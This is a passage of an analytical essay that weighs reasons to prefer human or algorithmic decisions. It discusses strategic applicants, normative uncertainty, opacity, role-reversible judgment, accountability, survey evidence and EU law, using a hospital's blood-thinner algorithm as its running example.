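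Limits catch only errors that produce absurd values. If the misread test leads to a dose of 7 milligrams instead of 5, the dose is still within the range and nobody notices. A choice between treating and not treating has no absurd value to rule out, so the doctors would have to limit something else. They could, for example, list patients who must never get the drug, or require a doctor's decision when the algorithm would treat far more patients than usual.

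### When people choose what to reveal

Combining a human and an algorithm can also change the information they receive when that information comes from the people being judged. Loan applicants, defendants and insurance customers choose what to say about themselves, and if they know the decision rule, they can say whatever gets them the decision they want. Iakovlev (2026), in *Adversarial Elicitation*, argues that a known chance of facing a human can prevent this.

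Suppose a lender can give each applicant all, part or none of the loan he asks for. Half the applicants are safe and half are risky. Each knows which he is, and all of them want as much money as possible. The lender wants to give safe applicants the full loan and risky ones nothing. The application form has two boxes, "safe" and "risky", and nobody can check whether an applicant ticks the right one.

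If an algorithm gives the full loan to everyone who ticks "safe", everyone will tick "safe". A human lender working alone may not learn anything either, because safe and risky applicants have the same reason to tick whichever box impresses her. Now suppose that each application has a 50 percent chance of going to the algorithm and a 50 percent chance of going to the human, and that the applicant doesn't know which. The algorithm still gives the full loan for "safe" and nothing for "risky". Iakovlev's argument then goes as follows:

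1. All applicants want the same thing, so if one box paid better on average, everyone would tick it. If some people tick each box, the two boxes must pay the same.
2. With the algorithm, "safe" pays one full loan more than "risky".
3. The human decides just as often, so to balance this she must pay one full loan more for "risky" than for "safe". She can do that only by giving the full loan for "risky" and nothing for "safe".
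4. She would do that only if she were certain that the people who tick "risky" are safe and the people who tick "safe" are risky.

The safe applicants therefore all tick "risky" and the risky ones all tick "safe". The human understands this, so he can tell exactly which applicants are safe. An applicant has an even chance of the full loan whichever box he ticks, so he gains nothing by switching. Iakovlev calls this the "Socrates Effect".

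Studies that compare the accuracy of people and algorithms usually give both the same files, so they can't detect this effect. Working alone, neither the human nor the algorithm would learn anything from the form. Scoring them separately inside the combined system would be even more misleading, because the human would be right every time and the algorithm wrong every time. An auditor might then remove the algorithm, and the applicants would no longer have a reason to reveal what they are.

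In this example, getting the information means that half of all applicants get exactly the wrong decision. If the lender's loss is the square of the gap between the loan given and the right one, the average loss is 0.5. Ignoring the form and lending everyone half the amount would lose only 0.25. Iakovlev proposes automating more cases while making the algorithm's two loans closer in size. If the algorithm decides a share x of cases, its two loans have to differ by (1 − x)/x of the full amount, which is 11 percent when x is 0.9 and 1 percent when x is 0.99. But with this measure of loss, the lender's smallest possible average loss is then 1/(4x), which falls towards 0.25 as x rises and never goes below it.

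To profit from what it learns, the lender needs two offers that applicants value equally but that are worth different amounts to the lender. This is possible if applicants dislike risk. Suppose an applicant values a loan by the square root of its size. He is then indifferent between 42 percent of the loan for certain and a 79 percent chance of two thirds of it. If the lender gives the certain offer to risky applicants and the gamble to safe ones, its average loss is about 0.235, slightly better than 0.25. With an algorithm alone, applicants who didn't care which offer they got might tick boxes at random. Even a small chance of facing the human rules that out, so the lender can automate almost every case, but not all. The gains in Iakovlev's two numerical examples, both about health insurance, are also modest. The insurer can guarantee itself a payoff about 10 percent higher than without communication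 in one example and about 1 percent higher in the other.

The result depends on strong assumptions. Applicants must know the algorithm's rule and the chance of facing a human, and applicants of every type must want the same thing. The human must know what each message implies and respond in the lender's best interest, which is demanding given how people have performed as reviewers. With more than two types of applicant, the lender can generally get only the answer to a yes-or-no question.

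Iakovlev also excludes the case in which everyone sends the same message. He acknowledges that none of these arrangements can eliminate it, but cites experimental evidence that people tend to avoid it. The exclusion matters a great deal here. If a few safe applicants honestly tick "safe", the human will start lending a little to people who tick that box. Ticking "safe" is then better for everybody than ticking "risky", so more applicants switch until they all tick "safe". Since honesty is the most natural answer for a safe applicant, the lender shouldn't count on the pattern lasting.

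People's answers depend on who will read them, even without such exact conditions. This gives lenders and courts another reason to keep some human decisions, separate from the argument for splitting patients between two decision-makers to limit regret. It matters less for the blood thinner, because a patient who knows about her ulcer has good reason to mention it. It would matter more for a drug that people want whether or not they need it, such as a strong painkiller.

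## Are there reasons to prefer one decision-maker that accuracy does not capture?

*Hardwiring Hercules* (Cox, 2026) cites two cases among the standard complaints about decisions by machine. Catherine Taylor could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her file, and the mistake stood until someone checked. An algorithm cut Tammy Dobbs's medical assistance in half because it ignored one of her health conditions, which came out only through a lawsuit. Both women had good reason to complain, but both were harmed by errors, so a program that made fewer errors than the officials it replaced would answer their complaints.

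Two tests help identify objections to an algorithm that give a reason other than accuracy to prefer a human. The accuracy test is whether the objection would stand if the algorithm made no more errors than the human. If it wouldn't, the objection is about accuracy, however it is worded. The opacity test is whether the objection would still favor the human if her reasoning were as hard to follow as the algorithm's. An objection that fails the opacity test may be sound, but it applies to doctors and judges too, so it gives no reason to prefer them.

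Some objections to algorithms are concerns about accuracy, even when people don't phrase them that way. For example, people often say that a program treats them as a statistic. Usually they fear that it will miss something unusual about them, and a hospital can count how often that happens. If they fear that it will do worse for people like them, the hospital can count errors separately for each group.

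Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that automated decisions rely so heavily on what can be quantified that the decision itself changes. The hospital wanted to know whether a blood thinner would be good for a patient, but it ended up asking whether the drug prevents more strokes than it causes bleeds among people with similar charts. A woman who has watched her mother live with the effects of a stroke may fear a stroke far more than a bleed. An algorithm that made no errors by the hospital's scoring could still decide badly for her, but so could a doctor who aimed at the same score. The hospital could have either one ask her which she fears more. The problem is the scoring, which the hospital can partly correct once it knows what is missing.

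### When nobody is sure what "better" means

The hospital may also be unsure how to correct its scoring. It may be unable to decide, for instance, whether a bleed is as bad as a stroke or three times as bad. Cox calls this *normative uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about what one ought to do that remains even when all the facts are known. It differs from a failure of alignment, in which people know what they want but the system does something else. For example, Cox describes a children's television show in which some children tell "Daddy Robot" to make sure they never have to clean their playroom again, and he puts them in the trash.

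Cox uses this against a popular argument for machines:

1. Defenders of algorithms say that people have no right to a human decision, only to the better decision, whoever makes it.
2. "Better" requires a measure, and in hard cases even a single, well-informed person may not know which measure is right.
3. A conventional program needs one objective, so its designers choose the measure they find most plausible.
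4. Acting only on the most plausible measure can be irrational.
5. So a program can follow its measure perfectly and still not give the better decision.

The fourth step is the important one, and Cox supports it with two imaginary court cases. In the first, the theory of law that the judge thinks is more likely to be correct allows either ruling, while a rival theory allows only a ruling for the plaintiff. Ruling for the plaintiff is therefore safe under both theories, but a program that uses only the favored theory might rule for the defendant. In the second, the judge is 90 percent confident in a theory that favors the defendant, but under which ruling for the plaintiff would be only a minor mistake. Under the rival theory, ruling for the defendant would be a huge mistake. A program that uses only the favored theory would take a 10 percent chance of the huge mistake to avoid the minor one.

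The hospital can get into the same difficulty. Suppose it is 70 percent confident that harm should score −1 and 30 percent confident that it should score −3, and that 60 percent of a group would benefit from the drug. Treating the whole group scores 0.2 per patient on the first scale and −0.6 on the second. The weighted average is

0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × (−0.6) = −0.04

so the hospital should not treat, although the scoring it finds more plausible favors treatment.

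So far, nothing here requires a human. The hospital could simply program the average, which counts each harm as −1.6. But both scales above happen to score a benefit as +1. Someone could just as well fix the harm at −1 and score the benefit as either 1 or one third. Taken separately, each scale still gives the same advice as before, yet the average becomes

0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × (−0.2) = 0.08

and now the hospital should treat. Cox stresses that nobody has found a general way to compare moral or legal theories that don't share a scale. A programmer can't get around this, and neither can a doctor.

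According to Cox, human and algorithmic decision-makers differ in their "scope of choice", meaning how much they settle at once. Whoever installs a conventional program settles thousands of cases in advance. A judge can take one case at a time, and she may learn from a strange new case that a principle she relied on was wrong. Cox doesn't think this always favors people. Human drivers also need fixed rules because they have no time to think, and a rule against swerving for squirrels may be worth having even if it fails for kangaroos. Courts are different because confronting hard cases is part of their job.

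This objection passes both tests. If people don't know which measure is right, they can't say that the algorithm makes fewer errors, and the judge's advantage doesn't depend on her being able to explain herself. But Cox offers no evidence that judges or doctors handle this uncertainty well. The objection is also aimed at programs with one fixed objective. Cox notes that computer scientists are working on machines that treat their objective as uncertain, and such a machine might be able to flag its uncertainty and pass the case on. For the blood thinner, which the hospital gives to many similar patients, a fixed scoring that a committee reviews every year seems better than letting each doctor use her own.

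### Decisions that people can plan around

Vaassen (2022) objects to opacity in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* even when assuming that the algorithm is reliable and fair. On this account, a decision is opaque to someone who can't grasp what caused it. A factor is a cause if changing it alone would change the outcome or its probability. If better references would have got an applicant the job, her references explain the rejection. Knowing this, she can see what to improve before she applies again.

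People prepare for important decisions about them by studying for a degree, driving carefully to keep their insurance cheap, or building a record that a bank will like. If nobody can tell them what counts, Vaassen argues, they lose some of their ability to shape their own lives, and it becomes harder to hold them responsible for the result. A second opinion doesn't solve this, since it may confirm that a rejection was correct and still leave the applicant with no idea what to do next. Vaassen points to a review of over 100 texts on explainable AI, which listed 28 things that people want from it but did not include the ability of those affected to influence later decisions.

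The objection easily passes the accuracy test but fails the opacity test, as Vaassen accepts, because a hiring committee that hides its real criteria does the same damage as an opaque program. The algorithm may even be easier to plan around, because the hospital can rerun it on an altered chart. If its output rules out the blood thinner for a woman, a nurse can check whether treating her blood pressure would change the result. A patient whose treatment is decided by doctors doesn't know which doctor will be on duty next time.

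The hospital would satisfy Vaassen only if it explained its decisions in terms of things patients can change. "You are 84" may be the true cause of a decision, but the patient can't act on it. A bank has a further problem, because applicants who know a rule may learn to satisfy it only on paper.

### A judge who could stand in the dock

Some legal scholars want human judges however good the machines become. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, rest their case on "role-reversibility". Their argument is roughly this:

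1. In a democracy, those who pass judgment should be liable to the same judgment themselves. Judging is then a form of self-rule.
2. A juror could one day be a defendant. A program could not.
3. So a program should not pass judgment on people, even if it is more accurate.

Their main example is the criminal jury, though they don't claim that juries came about for this reason. They add that courts won't be ready for robot judges until robots can also be defendants.

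The dispute is mostly about the first step. If role reversal matters because it makes jurors careful and humble, researchers should be able to find its value in their verdicts, and a program that produced equally careful verdicts would do just as well. The objection is then about results. If role reversal matters in itself, as part of what it means for citizens to govern one another, then no record of good verdicts can replace it, and the objection passes both tests.

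Courts may not provide much role reversal now. A wealthy judge who sentences people for welfare fraud could in theory face the same charge, but she knows that she never will. Drivers who vote to let a program decide traffic cases have also put themselves under its judgment. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could answer that voting for a rule is not the same as looking at the person it applies to.

A later paper, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (Henderson and Brennan-Marquez, 2023), connects the idea with mercy. It argues that people who know they might need mercy are readier to show it, and that mercy cannot be automated, even in principle. A programmer could tell a program to reduce sentences for first offenders, but everyone who met the condition would then have a claim to the reduction, so it would look more like a rule than like mercy. But judges who are free to be lenient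 are also free to be harsh, and those who override risk scores have often treated Black defendants more harshly.

Role reversal matters most when a community blames and punishes one of its members. It matters little for the blood thinner, because a cardiologist who prescribes the drug is not passing judgment on anyone, even though she may well need it herself one day.

### Someone to answer for it

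If the fear of losing her license makes a doctor more careful, her patients do better and her record already includes that benefit. The hospital would count the benefit twice if it also listed accountability as a separate reason to prefer her. But a patient who has bled may want somebody to tell her why it happened and to bear some of the consequences, even if few patients bleed.

*Introducing the "Hard" Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence* (Avery, 2026) brings together several versions of this idea in law. Avery describes a woman who goes to a small-claims court to contest a fine. A program might apply the rules flawlessly to her statement and return the correct ruling, but the hearing was also supposed to give her a person who listens, responds to her arguments and stands behind the reasons. The legal scholar Frank Pasquale considers this exchange between persons part of due process.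 Another scholar, Joshua Davis, argues that only a being with its own point of view can endorse a reason or take the blame for it. Avery allows that this may be wrong about machines, because the science of consciousness is incomplete.

Still, the reasons a judge stands behind may not be the ones that moved him, even if he is completely honest. Cox imagines a judge who is torn equally between two legal theories. The case is easy under either theory, but they favor opposite sides. Cox argues that it is rational for the judge to toss a coin. He can't say so in his opinion, because a ruling based on a coin toss would be wrong under both theories, so he gives the winning side's reasons instead. The litigant won't learn from him what settled her case, but she can hold him to the reasons he has publicly committed himself to.

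Some evidence suggests that people care who wrote a ruling. In an earlier experiment by Avery, participants read the same ruling about the use of a public park. Some learned that judges had done all the work, some that AI had helped with the research, and some that AI had done both the research and the drafting. Participants saw the least moral authority in the ruling when AI had drafted it, and AI research alone also reduced its authority somewhat. Experiments with legislation had similar results. Since the text never changed, its quality can't explain the difference. However, the experiments measured only how people regard a ruling, which may change as they get used to AI. Moral authority also matters less for a prescription than for a ruling.

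Accountability matters at any level of accuracy, because errors will still happen, and it does not require a transparent decision process, because an opaque doctor can still lose her license. But the person who answers for a decision does not have to be the one who made it. The hospital could name a senior doctor who answers for everything the algorithm decides, meets patients who have been harmed, and has the power to switch it off. Without that power, she would only be there to take the blame. Even with it, she may stop feeling responsible. Avery cites an experiment by Salatino and colleagues as evidence that people tend to defer to AI in morally difficult decisions and feel less responsible as a result.

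### The case for judging by results

Coglianese and Lai think that objections of this kind hold machines to an ideal that governments have never met. Officials get tired, forget things and have prejudices. Committees are also prone to groupthink, and some members leave the work to others. Coglianese and Lai consider legislatures and courts algorithms too, since they turn inputs into decisions by set procedures. They want officials to ask, case by case, whether the task suits machine learning and whether the program would demonstrably improve on current practice, and they don't conclude that machines should take over.

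That is a sensible way to choose a tool for sorting tax returns, but a less convincing answer to the arguments about role reversal and accountability. Citizens can sit on a jury, vote out a legislature and question an official. Calling these institutions and officials algorithms doesn't show that a program could give citizens equivalent powers.

In *Robophobia*, Woods treats the preference for humans as a bias that causes deaths. In studies Woods cites, patients preferred a human provider even after hearing that the machine was more effective. One explanation is that they are gambling, because they expect the machine to be better on average but think a human is more likely to get their own case exactly right. Woods thinks such explanations make the preference understandable but don't justify it, and that any machine's risk should be compared with the risk of the alternative.

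Woods's own comparisons are sometimes too favorable to the machine. One compares Tesla's figure of a crash every 3.34 million miles with its driver assistance on to a crash every 492,000 miles for American cars in general. But people were supervising the Teslas, and they tended to use the system on highways, where crashes are rarer. Woods also recommends accepting some machines that are still worse than people, if they will soon be better. Today's patients would then get worse care so that later patients could get better care. The hospital can instead let the algorithm make recommendations that nobody acts on until its record is good enough.

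Woods draws a more useful distinction between choices that affect only the chooser and choices that affect others. He imagines Alfred, who pays extra for a human doctor with a lower success rate because he likes the warmth. That choice is largely Alfred's own business. But Alfred also takes his child to that doctor, drives himself around town because he distrusts self-driving cars, and ignores his bank's algorithm when he manages its loans. In these cases, his preference puts other people at risk. By this reasoning, the hospital could let a patient ask for a doctor's decision about her own drug, but it needs a better reason than its staff's unease to give every patient the less accurate decision-maker.

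Woods concedes that an algorithm is the wrong choice if people don't want to state exactly what they are trying to maximize, "perhaps because we do not know". This fits well with Cox's argument.

The legal scholar Aziz Huq has looked for a justification of a general right to a human decision and found none that works, according to The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*. Huq points out that people make many judgments before a program is used on its first case, such as choosing its data and its goal. The demand for a human decision is therefore a demand for human judgment at a particular moment, after the program has produced a decision about someone.

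Huq doubts that an individual's appeal is the best point for human review. In Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*, he considers students who can appeal to a human against a program's grades. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 students get a grade that is too low, and 100 students appeal, 20 of them with good reason. If the reviewers correct 15 of those 20 grades and wrongly raise 20 others, the number of wrong grades rises from 50 to 55. If wealthy parents are the most likely to appeal, their children also get most of the undeserved grades. Huq would instead give people a claim to a "well-calibrated" program, one that is accurate and respects privacy, equality and due process. He would have reviewers examine the program's performance as a whole.

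The example is a good argument against using appeals to reduce errors, but the woman with the fine may still deserve a hearing. A hospital could offer patients a hearing without letting reviewers overturn decisions on instinct. A doctor could listen to the patient, add any missing facts to her chart, and run the program again.

### What people choose when asked

In *Worse Than Human*, Bambauer and Risch asked Americans whether they would want a human or an algorithm to make a decision about them. They recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and kept 3,971 responses. Each person read about one decision, about a coffee shop's gift card, a traffic fine, a bank loan or a place in a clinical trial of a promising treatment. The survey randomly assigned the decision to a human or an algorithm, described both, and let the person switch. It varied how often each made mistakes, and whether the algorithm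 was faster or offered a better deal, such as a fine of $200 instead of $300.

Overall, 52.2 percent chose the algorithm. It was most popular for the bank loan, at 58 percent, and least popular for the traffic fine, at 44 percent. The clinical trial, which is closest to the hospital's choice, split people evenly. The table averages over all four decisions and all error rates:

| The algorithm compared with the human | Share who chose the algorithm |
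|---|---|
| Same price, same speed | 38% |
| Same price, faster | 47% |
| Better price, same speed | 57% |
| Better price, faster | 66% |

When price and speed were the same and nobody knew the error rates, 65 percent chose the human, perhaps because they guessed that humans make fewer mistakes. But 60 percent still chose the human after learning that both had a low error rate, which suggests that many people prefer a human for reasons other than accuracy.

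Bambauer and Risch call this preference mild because practical advantages easily overcame it. They write that it reversed when the algorithm was either faster or cheaper, but by their own averages speed alone did not reverse it, and the price differences were large. Some people would accept a higher error rate to save money. When the human had a low error rate and the algorithm a high one, 17 percent chose the algorithm at the same price and 34 percent chose it when it was cheaper. People also tended to keep whichever decision-maker the survey had assigned to them, so an institution that picks the default partly creates the preference it later observes.

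People in the survey had nothing real at stake, and people who earn money through a website may be unusually comfortable with algorithms. The main survey also left out criminal punishment, where the argument for human judges is strongest. A pilot did include a criminal verdict, and people were no more likely to want a human to decide it than to decide the traffic fine. This suggests that many people don't share Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's intuition, at least when the trial is imaginary, but it doesn't refute their claim, which is about how a democracy should work.

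### What European law requires

Since May 2018, Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection regulation, has given people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it significantly affects them. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, that other laws authorize, or that the person has explicitly agreed to. If the decision relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give her own view and contest the result. The rules are stricter for health data, so the hospital would generally need the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

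Tech Policy Press' *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* says there is no guidance on what counts as a significant effect or on how to judge the quality of human review. The EU's Court of Justice has since closed one loophole, ruling in December 2023 that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on it. A hospital therefore can't avoid the GDPR's Article 22 just by calling its algorithm an adviser.

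The EU's AI Act of 2024 also requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems. Developers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, notice when they are relying on them too much, and override or stop them. Under the Act as adopted, this requirement was due to start in August 2026 for systems used in areas such as hiring, credit and the courts, and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing both dates and rewording the GDPR's Article 22, so a hospital would need to check the versions now in force.

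Neither law makes clear which objection human review is meant to address. The evidence Green collected suggests that reviewers often fail to catch errors. If the purpose is instead to give people a hearing, it matters more whether the reviewer ever speaks to them. An official who silently approves a screen of decisions neither catches errors nor gives anyone a hearing.

### Which objections are independent of accuracy

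| Objection to the algorithm | Does it stand if the algorithm makes no more errors? | Does it favor a human who is just as opaque? | What would meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
| It misses unusual facts, or fails some groups | No | Only if she makes fewer such errors | Counting errors, group by group |
| Its score leaves out things that matter | Yes | Only if she isn't tied to the same score | Better scoring, and asking the patient |
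| Nobody is sure which measure is right | Yes | Yes, if she can decide case by case | Settling fewer cases at once, and reopening the scoring |
| People can't plan around its decisions | Yes | No | Explanations that people can act on |
| A judge should be open to the same judgment | Yes, if this matters in itself | Yes | A human judge |
| Someone must answer for the decision | Yes, apart from the effect on carefulness | Yes | A named person with the power to change or stop it |

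Only the role-reversal argument strictly requires a human decision-maker, and it applies mainly to courts. Normative uncertainty is a reason to prefer a decision-maker that can still change its mind when a new case arrives, which for now usually means a person. The hospital could meet the other objections and still let the algorithm decide.

If the hospital keeps the doctors for one of these reasons, then by its original figures, five more patients in every 100 would go without a drug that would have helped them, and five more would take one that harms them. This assumes that patients resemble those in the algorithm's records.
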